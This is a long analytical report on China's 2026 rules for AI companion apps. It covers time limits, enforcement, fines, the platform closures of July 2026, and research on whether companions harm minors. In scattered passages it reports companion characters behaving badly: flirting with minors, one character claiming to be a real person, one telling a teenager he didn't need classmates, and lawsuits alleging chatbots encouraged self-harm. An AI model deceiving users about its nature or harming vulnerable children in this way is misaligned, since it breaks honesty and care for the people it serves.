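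In 2023 TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which they could exceed by entering a code. According to internal documents that became public in an American lawsuit, the limit reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Limits that people choose for themselves have done better. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom got an app for setting daily limits on their own phone use. Over 12 weeks, those with the app spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media and similar apps. These adults had volunteered for a study about phone use, and many wanted to cut down, whereas a 15-year-old whose mother sets the limit may want to get round it.

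Even less evidence supports the pop-up for dependent users. In a 2026 opinion article, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could hurt those who are already isolated, by stressing that their confidant can't really care about them. They reported no trial showing this harm, but the agencies haven't published one showing that the reminder helps, either. A company could test both possibilities fairly cheaply.

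### China's limits on gaming

China has set much stricter limits on online games. From November 2019, minors could play for 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

The largest independent study found no sign that the 2019 limits reduced heavy play. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week after the rules began as before. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling would be meaningful, so they didn't interpret this as a real increase.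 A further analysis of the 2021 limits gave a similar result.

The study's data didn't show players' ages, which is a serious weakness when judging a rule about minors. If minors held a fifth of the accounts that played heavily, stopping all of them would have cut heavy play by only 20%, and a modest rise among adults could have hidden that. The result makes it unlikely that the limits transformed gaming overall, but they might still have changed what many children did.

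Industry figures, by contrast, suggest that minors were playing less. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. In late 2022 an official industry association reported that more than three-quarters of young players spent under three hours a week on games, and declared the addiction problem basically solved. Tencent, however, could count only the minors it had identified. A boy who moved to his grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. Zendle and colleagues' data would still include his hours, but couldn't show that they were a child's.

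The 2021 limits probably greatly reduced play on accounts registered to minors, and reduced children's actual play by a smaller, unknown amount. Neither set of figures covers what the children did instead. Some may have slept more, and others probably watched short videos.

Even this would be harder to achieve with companion apps. Licensed games in China have to connect to a national system that checks players' names and identity numbers, and a few large companies dominate the games market. The Interim Measures created no such system for companions, and a teenager who reaches her limit can continue the conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. On the other hand, a company can see far more in a conversation than in a game, where it mostly sees how many hours someone plays. If a girl writes that she has stopped seeing her friends, a companion app could respond to that directly.

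Time spent is also a worse measure of addiction for companions than for games. A one-hour limit would cut most of the playing time of someone who used to play for five hours. It wouldn't reduce the use of a girl who gets all her comfort from an avatar in 40 minutes a night, though she may spend the rest of the evening waiting to talk to it again.

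## Penalties, and what companies did when the parallel ban took effect

In August, a character in one app's minor mode called a Beijing News reporter "husband", which probably breached the ban on virtual partners. Regulators can find such breaches in several ways, but the fines are small. The biggest changes of 2026 came from companies closing their companion features without any publicly known order.

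### How a regulator would find a breach

The simplest method is to open an account, claim to be 15 and ask a character for a relationship, as the reporters did. A regulator can also start from a complaint. Suppose a mother discovers that her 14-year-old son has a virtual girlfriend. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, the company must give her an easy way to complain, state how long a reply will take and tell her the outcome. She could also report the app to the local internet office, which coordinates supervision of companion services in its area.

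The office would then want to see what the virtual girlfriend wrote. Article 10 requires companies to keep network logs, but it doesn't specify whether these must include conversations or only details such as login times. Article 16 lets users delete their chat histories. If the boy deletes his, the company's logs may record that he spent two hours a night on the app but not what kind of relationship he had there, so his mother's screenshots could be better evidence.

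The case would be harder if the boy had registered with his father's identity number. The company would argue that it had taken "effective measures" to identify minors and had no reason to think he was one. The ban has no exception for honest mistakes, but a regulator would probably find it easier to criticise the age check than to punish the company for providing the virtual girlfriend.

For routine supervision, regulators rely heavily on safety assessments, which companies carry out themselves and submit to their provincial internet office. A company must do an assessment when it launches a service or adds a human-like feature, when the service reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users, when new technology changes the service substantially, or when the service may endanger national security or the public interest. The report must cover the company's protections for minors,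 its handling of complaints and its correction of serious problems. Provincial offices review these reports every year. If a company hasn't done its assessment properly, the office can order a new one and inspect the company on site.

This should catch a company that has no minor mode. It is less likely to catch one whose minor mode offers virtual boyfriends, because the company has little reason to disclose that in its own report. Algorithm filing has the same weakness. Companies describe their algorithms to the authorities, who check the filings once a year, but a general description wouldn't reveal that a particular virtual tutor's conversations become romantic.

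If a regulator finds a fairly serious risk, Article 29 allows it to summon the head of the company to a regulatory interview (约谈, *yuetan*). The company must then take the corrective steps officials require. An interview is quicker than a formal penalty, and regulators can combine it with pressure on app stores, which have their own duty to suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

### Whether the fines would deter a large company

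The fines in the Interim Measures are the same as those in the draft, as Ma summarises them. The regulator normally starts with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers people's life or health and has done harm. A company that offered virtual girlfriends to 14-year-olds could therefore avoid a fine by removing them when ordered to, unless the regulator considered the case serious.

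These fines would be small for a large company. *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (王智远, 2026), a commentary on the economics of AI companions, puts the revenue of ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang at about 2.27 million US dollars in the year to May 2026. That is roughly 42,000 yuan a day, so even this small product would bring in enough to cover the maximum fine in under five days. For MiniMax, the company behind Xingye, the maximum would be less than 0.04% of its 2025 revenue. The fines might well deter an amateur who publishes a virtual boyfriend, if the draft's penalties apply to individual users of digital human services as well as to companies.

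Suspension is a more serious threat. If Maoxiang had to close for two months, it would lose about 2.6 million yuan in revenue at the same rate, or 13 times the maximum fine.

Heavier fines are also possible, because Article 30 of the Interim Measures requires regulators to apply existing laws and State Council regulations first. The Measures' own fines apply only to breaches that those laws and regulations don't cover.

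| Source of the fine | Breach | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The Interim Measures; the draft, if adopted | Offering a minor a virtual partner or relative | 100,000 yuan; 200,000 yuan if the breach harms life or health |
| Law on the Protection of Minors | Inducing a minor to become addicted | 1 million yuan, or ten times the illegal income if that income is at least 1 million yuan |
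| Personal Information Protection Law | Processing the data of a child under 14 without a guardian's consent | 1 million yuan for refusing to correct it; 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |

Both laws also allow fines on the managers responsible, but neither mentions virtual partners. If a regulator could prove only that an app gave a 16-year-old a virtual boyfriend, it would probably be limited to the small fines in the first row. To impose a larger fine, it would also have to prove something like inducement to addiction, which is much harder. The September draft on minors' internet use could close this gap if the State Council issues it, because the limits on fines in departmental rules don't apply to State Council regulations.

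Criminal penalties are harsher, but they apply to different conduct, such as producing obscene material for profit. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app AlienChat to prison for that offense, and they appealed. Offering a minor a virtual mother without obscene content wouldn't risk that charge.

### Glow, Zhumengdao and the months before the ban

The earlier cases were also about sexual content. In April 2023 MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic material, according to Sixth Tone. Glow's product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created. MiniMax now runs another companion app, Xingye. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. An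 app offering romantic companions without sexual content would presumably have avoided both problems at the time.

The summons doesn't seem to have fixed Zhumengdao's problems for long. In late April and early May 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps, including Zhumengdao, EchoMe and Miaowu Xiaoshouji. As 冯 later recounted, the reporters found sexually suggestive conversations, intimate storylines for sale, and youth modes that users could skip with one tap. One character said middle school was not too early for romance.

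The response varied by place. By 28 May the internet office of Hangzhou's Yuhang district had pressed the company behind EchoMe, which is based there, to withdraw the app for corrections. The app was still missing from stores on 21 July. MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May and later returned with a restricted minor mode. A Shanghai official told Southern Metropolis Daily on 29 May that the office had passed the findings about Zhumengdao to the department that deals with AI companies. More than six weeks later the newspaper got much the same answer. Zhumengdao did add an age confirmation, and on 13 July it promised to review its existing characters as well as new ones.

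Shanghai was more active in a wider campaign against the misuse of AI. By 26 June it had removed over 14,000 AI agents, the Chinese platforms' term for customised assistants and characters, according to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026). The agents included gambling bots and tools for digitally undressing people, so the total is not a count of virtual partners. The city also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming rules and told them to check minors' identities strictly.

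### The closures of June and July

Several of China's biggest technology companies left the companion business, or moved it elsewhere, in the weeks around 15 July.

| Service | What closed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Its agents, on 30 June | A change to the feature |
| Miaoshi (NetEase Cloud Music) | The whole companion app, on 14 July | A normal business adjustment |
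| Qianwen, also known as Qwen (Alibaba) | Human-like and user-made agents on 10 July; the rest on 15 July | Upgrade and maintenance, for the first step |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Its agents, on 15 July | A "product function adjustment" |

Doubao's closure was the most gradual. On the afternoon of 15 July, Beijing News could still chat with recommended agents but could no longer create new ones, and by the evening the agents' tab was gone. Users had until 15 October to view and save their old conversations.

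Sixth Tone described those three months as time to migrate data to Maoxiang. But according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), the notice only advised users to take screenshots or export the text, and mentioned that they could create new characters in Maoxiang. After 15 October ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy, and users would no longer be able to view or restore it in Doubao. ByteDance doesn't seem to have published any account of what it did with the data after that date.

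The companies chose to end adults' relationships with virtual partners and to withdraw tools along with companions. The Interim Measures required neither. They still allow adults to have virtual partners, and they don't cover an agent that only helps with spreadsheets. Article 20 required the companies to tell users in advance if they ended a service, and Doubao gave 12 days' notice.

### Why the companies closed more than they had to

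Two of the companies chose the day the rules took effect for their closures, so the official reasons explain very little. The rules clearly prompted the closures, but it is less clear why the companies didn't remove the companions and keep the tools.

The companies may have run out of time. A person who works on AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily that they had to redo their safety assessments and closed the features before finishing the assessments. The Measures took effect only three months after publication. But if unfinished assessments had been the only problem, the companies could have paused their agents and reopened them later. Qianwen instead told users that it would delete their data, which suggests a permanent exit.

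Another explanation is that the companies couldn't control what users had made, which fits Zhang Linghan's point about the difficulty of inspecting every character. Tian Feng, who heads a technology research institute, told 冯 he thinks platforms feared open-ended responsibility for agents that users created, and that isolating them from the main app was the cheapest way to comply. ByteDance's decision to send users to Maoxiang supports this explanation, because Doubao can keep operating if a regulator suspends Maoxiang.

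王智远 argues that companions brought big platforms little money and a lot of legal risk, so closing them was an easy decision. MiniMax earns about five dollars per paying user from Xingye and its overseas version Talkie, compared with 56 dollars from MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo. Monthly downloads of Maoxiang on Apple devices fell from 2.64 million to 610,000 after its peak in 2025. 王智远 also writes that losing its agents hardly affected activity on Doubao, but the article appeared on 6 July, nine days before the closure, so this can only have been a prediction.

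王智远 also argues that a large platform would have needed a safety assessment even to keep a single tool. That seems wrong, because the Measures exclude tools without continuing emotional interaction. The company would still have had to make sure that its tools did not start offering such interaction.

The economic explanation and the one about control are more convincing together than separately. Companies that depend on AI companions, including those behind Xingye and Zhumengdao, stayed open under the same rules, and one unnamed companion company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it planned no major changes. Checking millions of conversations is worth the cost when companionship is the whole product, but for Alibaba it was a minor feature of a general assistant.

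Some users suspect a different motive behind the rules. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu suggested that the government wants women to have children and so bans any app that absorbs them too much. The story describes this suspicion as common but gives no evidence for it. The suspicion also fits the Measures poorly, since they expressly ban virtual partners only for minors.

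### The adults who lost their companions

The closures affected many people the ban on intimate relationships was never meant to protect. Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and that she never got to say goodbye.

China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) interviewed several others. One had begun talking to an agent based on a television character at a low point, when people around her dismissed her troubles as self-pity. Another had lost her boyfriend in a car accident in late June. She cloned his voice and entered his personality, his family history and their shared memories, hoping the agent would help her recover. Four days after she finished it, she learned that the service was closing, and felt she had lost him a second time.

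These interviews show that the losses were real, but not how common they were. A magazine looking for distressed users is less likely to interview people who deleted the app without much distress. Some users may also have been better off after a painful few weeks, but nobody seems to have followed up with them.

Some companions changed before they disappeared. One woman told the magazine that her "gentle older sister" became colder in April, three months before the ban, and refused to hug her because she was too young. She guessed that the platform had already begun to adjust. If she is an adult, restrictions designed for minors were also affecting her.

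Many users tried to move to other apps. According to ABC News, some uploaded their chat histories to recreate their partners, while others uninstalled the old apps in protest or urged people to telephone the authorities. A user can copy a character's description and paste in old conversations, but the new app runs on a different model with a different style, and it may not be able to take in two years of messages. Li said Maoxiang just wasn't the same.

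None of the apps that took in users from Doubao and Qianwen appears to have published how many of those users were minors. That number matters for judging the ban, because a 15-year-old who lost an AI boyfriend on Doubao might have given up on AI romance or moved to an app with weaker safeguards.

Some apps were less careful. When Southern Metropolis Daily looked at Miaowu Xiaoshouji again on 15 July, the app had added a real-name check, but its public characters still featured many sexualised images and a storyline about dating one's own younger sister. One character was described as a 16-year-old girl.

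On 15 July Beijing News found 344 complaints about AI agents on a consumer website. One came from a self-described minor who had paid for a virtual companion. The user complained that the app kept changing the companion's personality and restricting romantic characters without warning, and that there was no way to reach customer service. The company may have been obeying the ban, but the Measures still required it to have a working complaints channel. The Measures don't mention refunds, but under the Civil Code a parent who never approved the purchase could probably get the money back.

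### Enforcement since 15 July

On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. The first stage targeted, among other things, AI software that creates harmful characters and produces suggestive content. In the second stage, officials were to check how users enter and leave minor modes, whether those modes contain addictive features, and whether the children's sections of app stores offer unsuitable apps.

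The campaign should have ended around 20 November, but its results don't appear to be public yet. No fine under the Interim Measures had become public by early December either. Local offices don't publicise every penalty, so some fines may have gone unreported. Regulators may also have no need to fine a company that corrects its app after a warning.

The best public evidence on compliance is still Beijing News's August test, in which none of the eight apps reliably kept minors out of its adult version. The ninth-grader in that report had spent nearly 300 yuan on monthly passes. She mainly complained that her characters had become less reliable since late 2025 and that the app now charged for extra attempts at a reply. She did not report losing access to any character because of the ban.

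## Whether companion relationships harm minors

The ban on virtual partners and relatives rests on general claims about companions and children, and its supporters seem to rely on five of them:

1. Many minors use AI companions.
2. Some of them become strongly attached.
3. The attachment displaces human relationships or makes distress worse.
4. Minors are more at risk than adults.
5. Virtual partners and relatives do more harm than other characters, such as friends or tutors.

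The claims about age and about roles have the least evidence, though they matter most because the ban covers only intimate relationships with minors.

### The survey behind the Chinese figures

On the day the Interim Measures took effect, Xinhua cited a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and over 20% reportedly wanted to chat only with AI. The second figure has become Chinese media's standard evidence that children are withdrawing into AI.

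Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, describes it in *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力* (2026). The team questioned 8,563 pupils, chosen by multistage random sampling, from primary to senior secondary school in towns and villages across seven provinces and municipalities. The sample is much better than in most surveys of AI use. The fieldwork ran from June to August 2025, according to 李瑞璇's *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位* (2026), so the results are now more than a year old.

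The exact figure is 21.5%, and the statement pupils agreed with in Sun's article is "want to chat with AI, don't want to chat with real people". Press versions add the word "only". A 12-year-old who has just quarrelled with her best friend might well agree with Sun's wording without having given up on people.

It is also unclear whether the 21.5% is a share of all the pupils surveyed or only of those who use AI. People's Daily's *AI成为未成年人“聊天搭子”，如何引导* (2026) attributes the figure to "children" and puts overall AI use at 61.7%. Zou (2026), in *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds*, reports that 71% of respondents use AI for homework. Since only 61.7% have used AI at all, the 71% must be a share of AI users. The 21.5% probably is too, because a pupil who has never used AI could hardly prefer chatting with it. If so, about 13% of all the pupils surveyed agreed with the statement.

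Even among AI users, agreement with a statement like this may be a poor guide to behaviour. Only 35.2% said they chatted with AI or confided in it, yet 46.4% agreed that when something troubled them they only wanted to ask AI. If both figures refer to AI users, at least a tenth of them said they wanted to take their worries only to AI but didn't report confiding in it. The statements also concern AI in general, so the survey doesn't measure how many pupils had a virtual boyfriend or mother.

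Alibaba's Qianwen charity programme and Jinan University collected 7,316 survey responses from rural secondary pupils between July and October 2026. 秦小杰's *首份县域学生AI素养实证发布报告* (2026) reports what the pupils know about AI and whether their schools teach it, but gives no figure for AI companions.

### Surveys in other countries

The best-known foreign figure is from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families. It found that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). The nonprofit's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) included younger children. Two other surveys asked about chatbots of every kind. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* covers one by the Pew Research Center, and Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens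 Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* compares three countries.

| Survey | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | AI companions, broadly defined | Nearly three-quarters had tried one; 52% used one regularly |
| Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Chatbots of any kind | 64% had used one; more than a quarter did so daily |
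| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 | AI of any kind | 86% had used it; 37% of users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it |
| Digital Wellness Lab | Nearly 2,850 teenagers in the US, Brazil and France | Chatbots | 46% of Brazilians and 36% of Americans used them daily |

Taken literally, the first two rows would mean that more American teenagers had used a companion than had used any chatbot. Differences in wording probably explain much of this. Common Sense Media's 2025 definition of a companion was broad enough to include ChatGPT when a teenager used it to talk about their day, so the three-quarters figure is a poor estimate of how many teenagers have the kind of relationship that China bans.

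Two articles also reported the same result from the 2025 survey in ways that sound opposite. 陈全 and 徐文琪, in *青少年转向AI“求陪伴”日趋普遍*, reported that 80% of teenagers spent more time with real friends than with chatbots. The Reporter for Kids' *Teens are increasingly turning to AI companions* reported that one in five spent at least as much time with an AI companion as with real friends.

The surveys do establish that confiding in AI is common among minors. They don't establish that virtual partners are.

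### How attached minors become

Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, told People's Daily that noticeably more of the hospital's adolescent patients now rely too heavily on chatting with AI. One 15-year-old girl in treatment kept mentioning a friend who was crucially important to her, and her doctor learned only after repeated questions that the friend was an AI. The video report *青少年AI聊天依赖增多* (2026) quotes doctors at the hospital as describing explosive growth in such cases over two years.

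Neither report gives the number of patients. A psychiatric hospital also sees mainly children who are already in distress, and doctors who have begun asking about AI will find more cases than doctors who haven't. But the claim is only that some minors become strongly attached, and a few well-described cases are enough to support it.

Common Sense Media's 2026 figures suggest a larger group with milder attachments. A quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. They made up about 9% of all the children who used AI. Among daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard. But many of them use it for homework, so this may reflect practical reliance, like an adult's on a search engine, rather than emotional attachment.

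The best experiment on minors, *I am here for you* (2025), examined how a chatbot's wording affects closeness. Kim, Xie and Yang recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in which a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas. The chatbot gives much the same advice in both, but in one it is warm and says it cares and will always be there, while in the other it is kind but explains that AI has no feelings.

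On a five-point scale, the children rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 on average and to the plainer one at 2.83, a gap of about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a change of wording. They also trusted the warm chatbot more, though by a smaller margin. Children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plainer one or liked both.

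This is good evidence that a design choice can make a chatbot more appealing to vulnerable children, but it isn't evidence of harm, because the children only read the conversations, without chatting with either bot, and nobody followed up with them afterwards.

### Loneliness can come first

In several surveys, children who used AI more were lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Sun reports that Chinese pupils under very high psychological stress were 29.6 percentage points more likely than those under very little to prefer chatting with AI to chatting with people. Among pupils who got on badly with their teachers, 51.2% preferred chatting with AI.

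If children who use AI companions are lonelier than other children, the companions may not be the cause. A girl who changes schools and loses her friends may turn to a companion because she is already lonely. Something else may also cause both the loneliness and the companion use. Depression, for example, can lead a boy to avoid his classmates and keep him awake at night with his phone.

Children who use a companion could be lonelier than those who don't, even if the companion reduces loneliness. Suppose 100 children who score 8 out of 10 for loneliness start using a companion, while another 100 who score 4 don't. If the companion reduces the users' loneliness to 6, a survey will still find them lonelier than the non-users. It would find the same if the companion had raised their loneliness to 9. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the same children before and after they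 start using a companion, and preferably decide at random who gets one.

Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the direction of causation in *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* They surveyed about 3,800 adolescents in China twice. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, but earlier dependence didn't predict later mental health problems. This counts against the simplest argument for harm, that dependence on AI causes mental health problems. However, the researchers asked about AI in general rather than companions specifically, and a two-wave survey could easily miss harm to the small number of children with intense relationships.

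Sun treats poor relationships and stress as causes of heavy AI use, but warns of a vicious circle in which children with weak social skills turn to AI and then lose more of those skills. This is plausible, and Huang's result doesn't rule it out for every child. Sun's survey couldn't test it because each pupil answered only once.

### Relief in the short term

Companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes experiments on adults in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and companions also relieved loneliness over a week of use. Participants felt better mainly because they felt heard.

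A stranger is a fairly low standard of comparison. In another experiment in the same review, people who texted a companion every day became less lonely, but those who texted another person, chosen at random, improved more. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in wellbeing relative to students without one. College students are closer in age to teenagers, but a wellness app is quite different from a virtual companion that plays a jealous husband.

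The review also cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped keep them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what would have happened without the app. But if reports of harm deserve attention before anyone has proved causation, these reports of benefit do too.

The evidence that companion relationships benefit minors is mostly self-reported. A secondary pupil in Henan whose parents work in Beijing told 李瑞璇 that she talked to AI after falling out with friends, because everyone around her thought she was in the wrong and the AI took her side unconditionally. She felt better afterwards, though she may not have learned whether her friends were right. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, nearly 40% of the teenagers who practised social skills with AI said they had used those skills with real people.

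A sixth-grade girl in the same Chinese article created a virtual boyfriend and asked him about periods, sexual assault and school violence. She needed someone to ask, and would never have raised these subjects with her parents. After she covered her camera and tested him, he correctly described her clothes and where she was sitting, and said he was a real person. She deleted her account. The article doesn't establish who or what was answering, but the episode shows how much a child may tell a character she trusts.

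Qin Ling, a Shanghai school researcher, visited more than 20 rural teaching sites where children left behind by migrant parents were using AI companion devices. Qin told People's Daily that chatting with AI can ease children's anxiety to some extent but does not solve the problem behind it. The head of one site in Qinghai asked whether the AI could be taught not to say only nice things.

### Longer studies, mostly of adults

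*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reports the largest experiment lasting several weeks. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have different kinds of conversation with it, for four weeks. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so the experiment doesn't show that heavy use caused these problems.

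*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and 439 of them again about a year later. All were adults, averaging about 30 years old at the start. People who used the app intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower wellbeing. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the end also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of that association.

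The effects were very small. A person whose initial use was one standard deviation above average had wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. On the scale of an IQ test, that would be less than half a point. An average this small could hide serious harm to a few people and benefit to others.

The study is also weaker evidence of displacement than its subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, suggests. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside later chatbot use. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have turned to the app after they began seeing fewer people. Nearly 63% of participants also dropped out, and the most intensive users were especially likely to do so. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't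 account for people who left for reasons the study didn't measure.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports a pattern in the wider research that fits these results. Companions can relieve loneliness, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people with little support from others. A product that comforts a teenager with supportive friends might therefore make things worse for a teenager who has none.

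No randomised experiment appears to have given minors a companion for several weeks and compared them with minors who had none. Researchers would struggle to get ethics approval to assign virtual partners to 14-year-olds. They could more easily study teenagers who already use chatbots, randomising their time limits or whether the chatbot's style is warm or plain.

### Teenagers' deaths and the lawsuits

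In a Chinese state radio report, Tong Lihua blamed virtual partners for suicides abroad. He didn't name the cases, but the best-known ones are American. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. According to her complaint, he had developed a romantic relationship with one of its characters. In September 2025, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado brought a similar suit over her death.

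According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's account based on court records, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. The ruling meant only that the claims deserved further examination. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia withdrew the case on 15 October. The Colorado case and two other family suits against the company also ended that month after settlements. All four cases were dismissed "with prejudice", so the families can't bring the same claims again. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't in the court record.

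Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. The filing doesn't show that the company was responsible for the deaths, since it had serious revenue problems as well as lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Other cases continue. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes a suit in which Kentucky's attorney general quotes conversations from 2025, some of them allegedly with children. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour when testing the app in October, after the company had added safety measures. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October. By late October, no court had ruled on those claims or found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

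Tong's statement therefore goes further than the courts have. The lawsuits are still useful evidence, because conversation logs can show whether an app detected that a child was in danger, directed the child to help, or encouraged the child to stay away from other people. A single clear failure shows that a safeguard didn't work, even if the child might have died anyway.

The cases can't show how often companions cause deaths. Suppose five million teenagers use companions and six in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 300 of the users would die each year even if companions had no effect, and some of them would probably have mentioned their distress to a chatbot. If companions raised the risk by 10%, there would be 30 more deaths, and nobody could identify those 30 deaths from the conversations alone.

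Lawsuits undercount the harm companions do to minors because some parents never see their child's messages and others don't want to sue. They also leave out benefits, such as when a companion persuades a teenager to call a helpline. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would instead need to compare users with non-users who were otherwise similar, including in how distressed they were before the users started.

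### Are minors at greater risk than adults?

Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults become emotionally attached to AI more easily because it is always available, endlessly patient and never disagrees. Those qualities would also appeal to a lonely 35-year-old, so they don't explain why children should be more vulnerable. Wang's claim covers older adults too, but the final Interim Measures dropped the CAC's December draft ban on services simulating older users' relatives, as Xin Yanyan points out in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026).

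People's Daily argues more specifically that adults know AI is a tool, while young children may take it for a real friend. This is probably true of many six-year-olds, but it is less true of teenagers. In Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 77% of those aged 13 to 18 rejected the idea that companions can feel, although 56% believed they can think or understand. But knowing that a character has no feelings may not prevent attachment, since adults cry over characters in novels.

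Sun's stronger argument is that children learn who they are partly from how other people react to them, so a child who hears only approval may be badly prepared for criticism. Zeng Weixi, a psychologist interviewed by 邹 and 刘, similarly expects teenagers to become less able to communicate if virtual companions replace human contact for a long time. An adult who spends two years with a virtual partner has usually already learned how to disagree with a friend, but a 12-year-old may still be learning and could miss practice that is difficult to make up later.

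The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kim and colleagues cite research in which younger adolescents, especially those under 15, were more likely to see chatbots as human. In the Chinese survey, primary pupils were the most likely to agree that they preferred AI to people, at just over 24%, compared with 21.5% overall. The gap is small, and young children may also have understood the statement differently.

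Young adults behave in much the same way. China Youth Daily's *超七成受访大学生同AI聊天倾诉* (2026) found that more than 70% of university students surveyed regarded AI as something they could chat with, and 23% chatted with it often. Of the students who talked to it in daily life, over half at least occasionally told it private matters instead of telling a person. Behavior doesn't seem to change sharply at 18, but the students answered different questions from the schoolchildren, so the surveys can't show which group is more vulnerable.

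No study appears to have made a proper comparison by measuring the same outcomes in minors and adults who use the same companion equally often. Even without one, the case for special protection of a ten-year-old is strong because of what psychologists know about young children generally, while the case for a 17-year-old rests much more on caution.

### Is a virtual partner worse than a virtual friend?

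A romantic character can act jealous, ask for promises of exclusivity or treat a girl's real boyfriend as a rival, which a tutor normally wouldn't do. A child may feel obliged to obey a virtual father or keep his secrets. These are good reasons to suspect that virtual partners and relatives are riskier. In the press tests, some characters behaved in these ways.

But the studies don't isolate the effect of the chatbot's role. Only about a dozen of the people who used chatbots throughout Zhang's study described them as romantic or intimate partners, far too few to compare with the rest. Heavy use and sharing personal information were also linked to lower wellbeing, whatever role the chatbot played. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a deliberately generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Its psychological impact was most strongly associated with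 how much agency users saw in it, how attached to it they felt and how engaged they were, all of which could also arise with a chatbot acting as a friend or homework assistant.

Kim and colleagues' experiment also counts against a sharp distinction between chatbots that act as partners or family and those that act as friends. The warm chatbot was at most a supportive friend and never flirted with the pupil or claimed to be family, yet changing its wording was enough to make children feel closer to it. The AI that told a lonely 16-year-old he didn't need to talk to his classmates wasn't playing a partner either.

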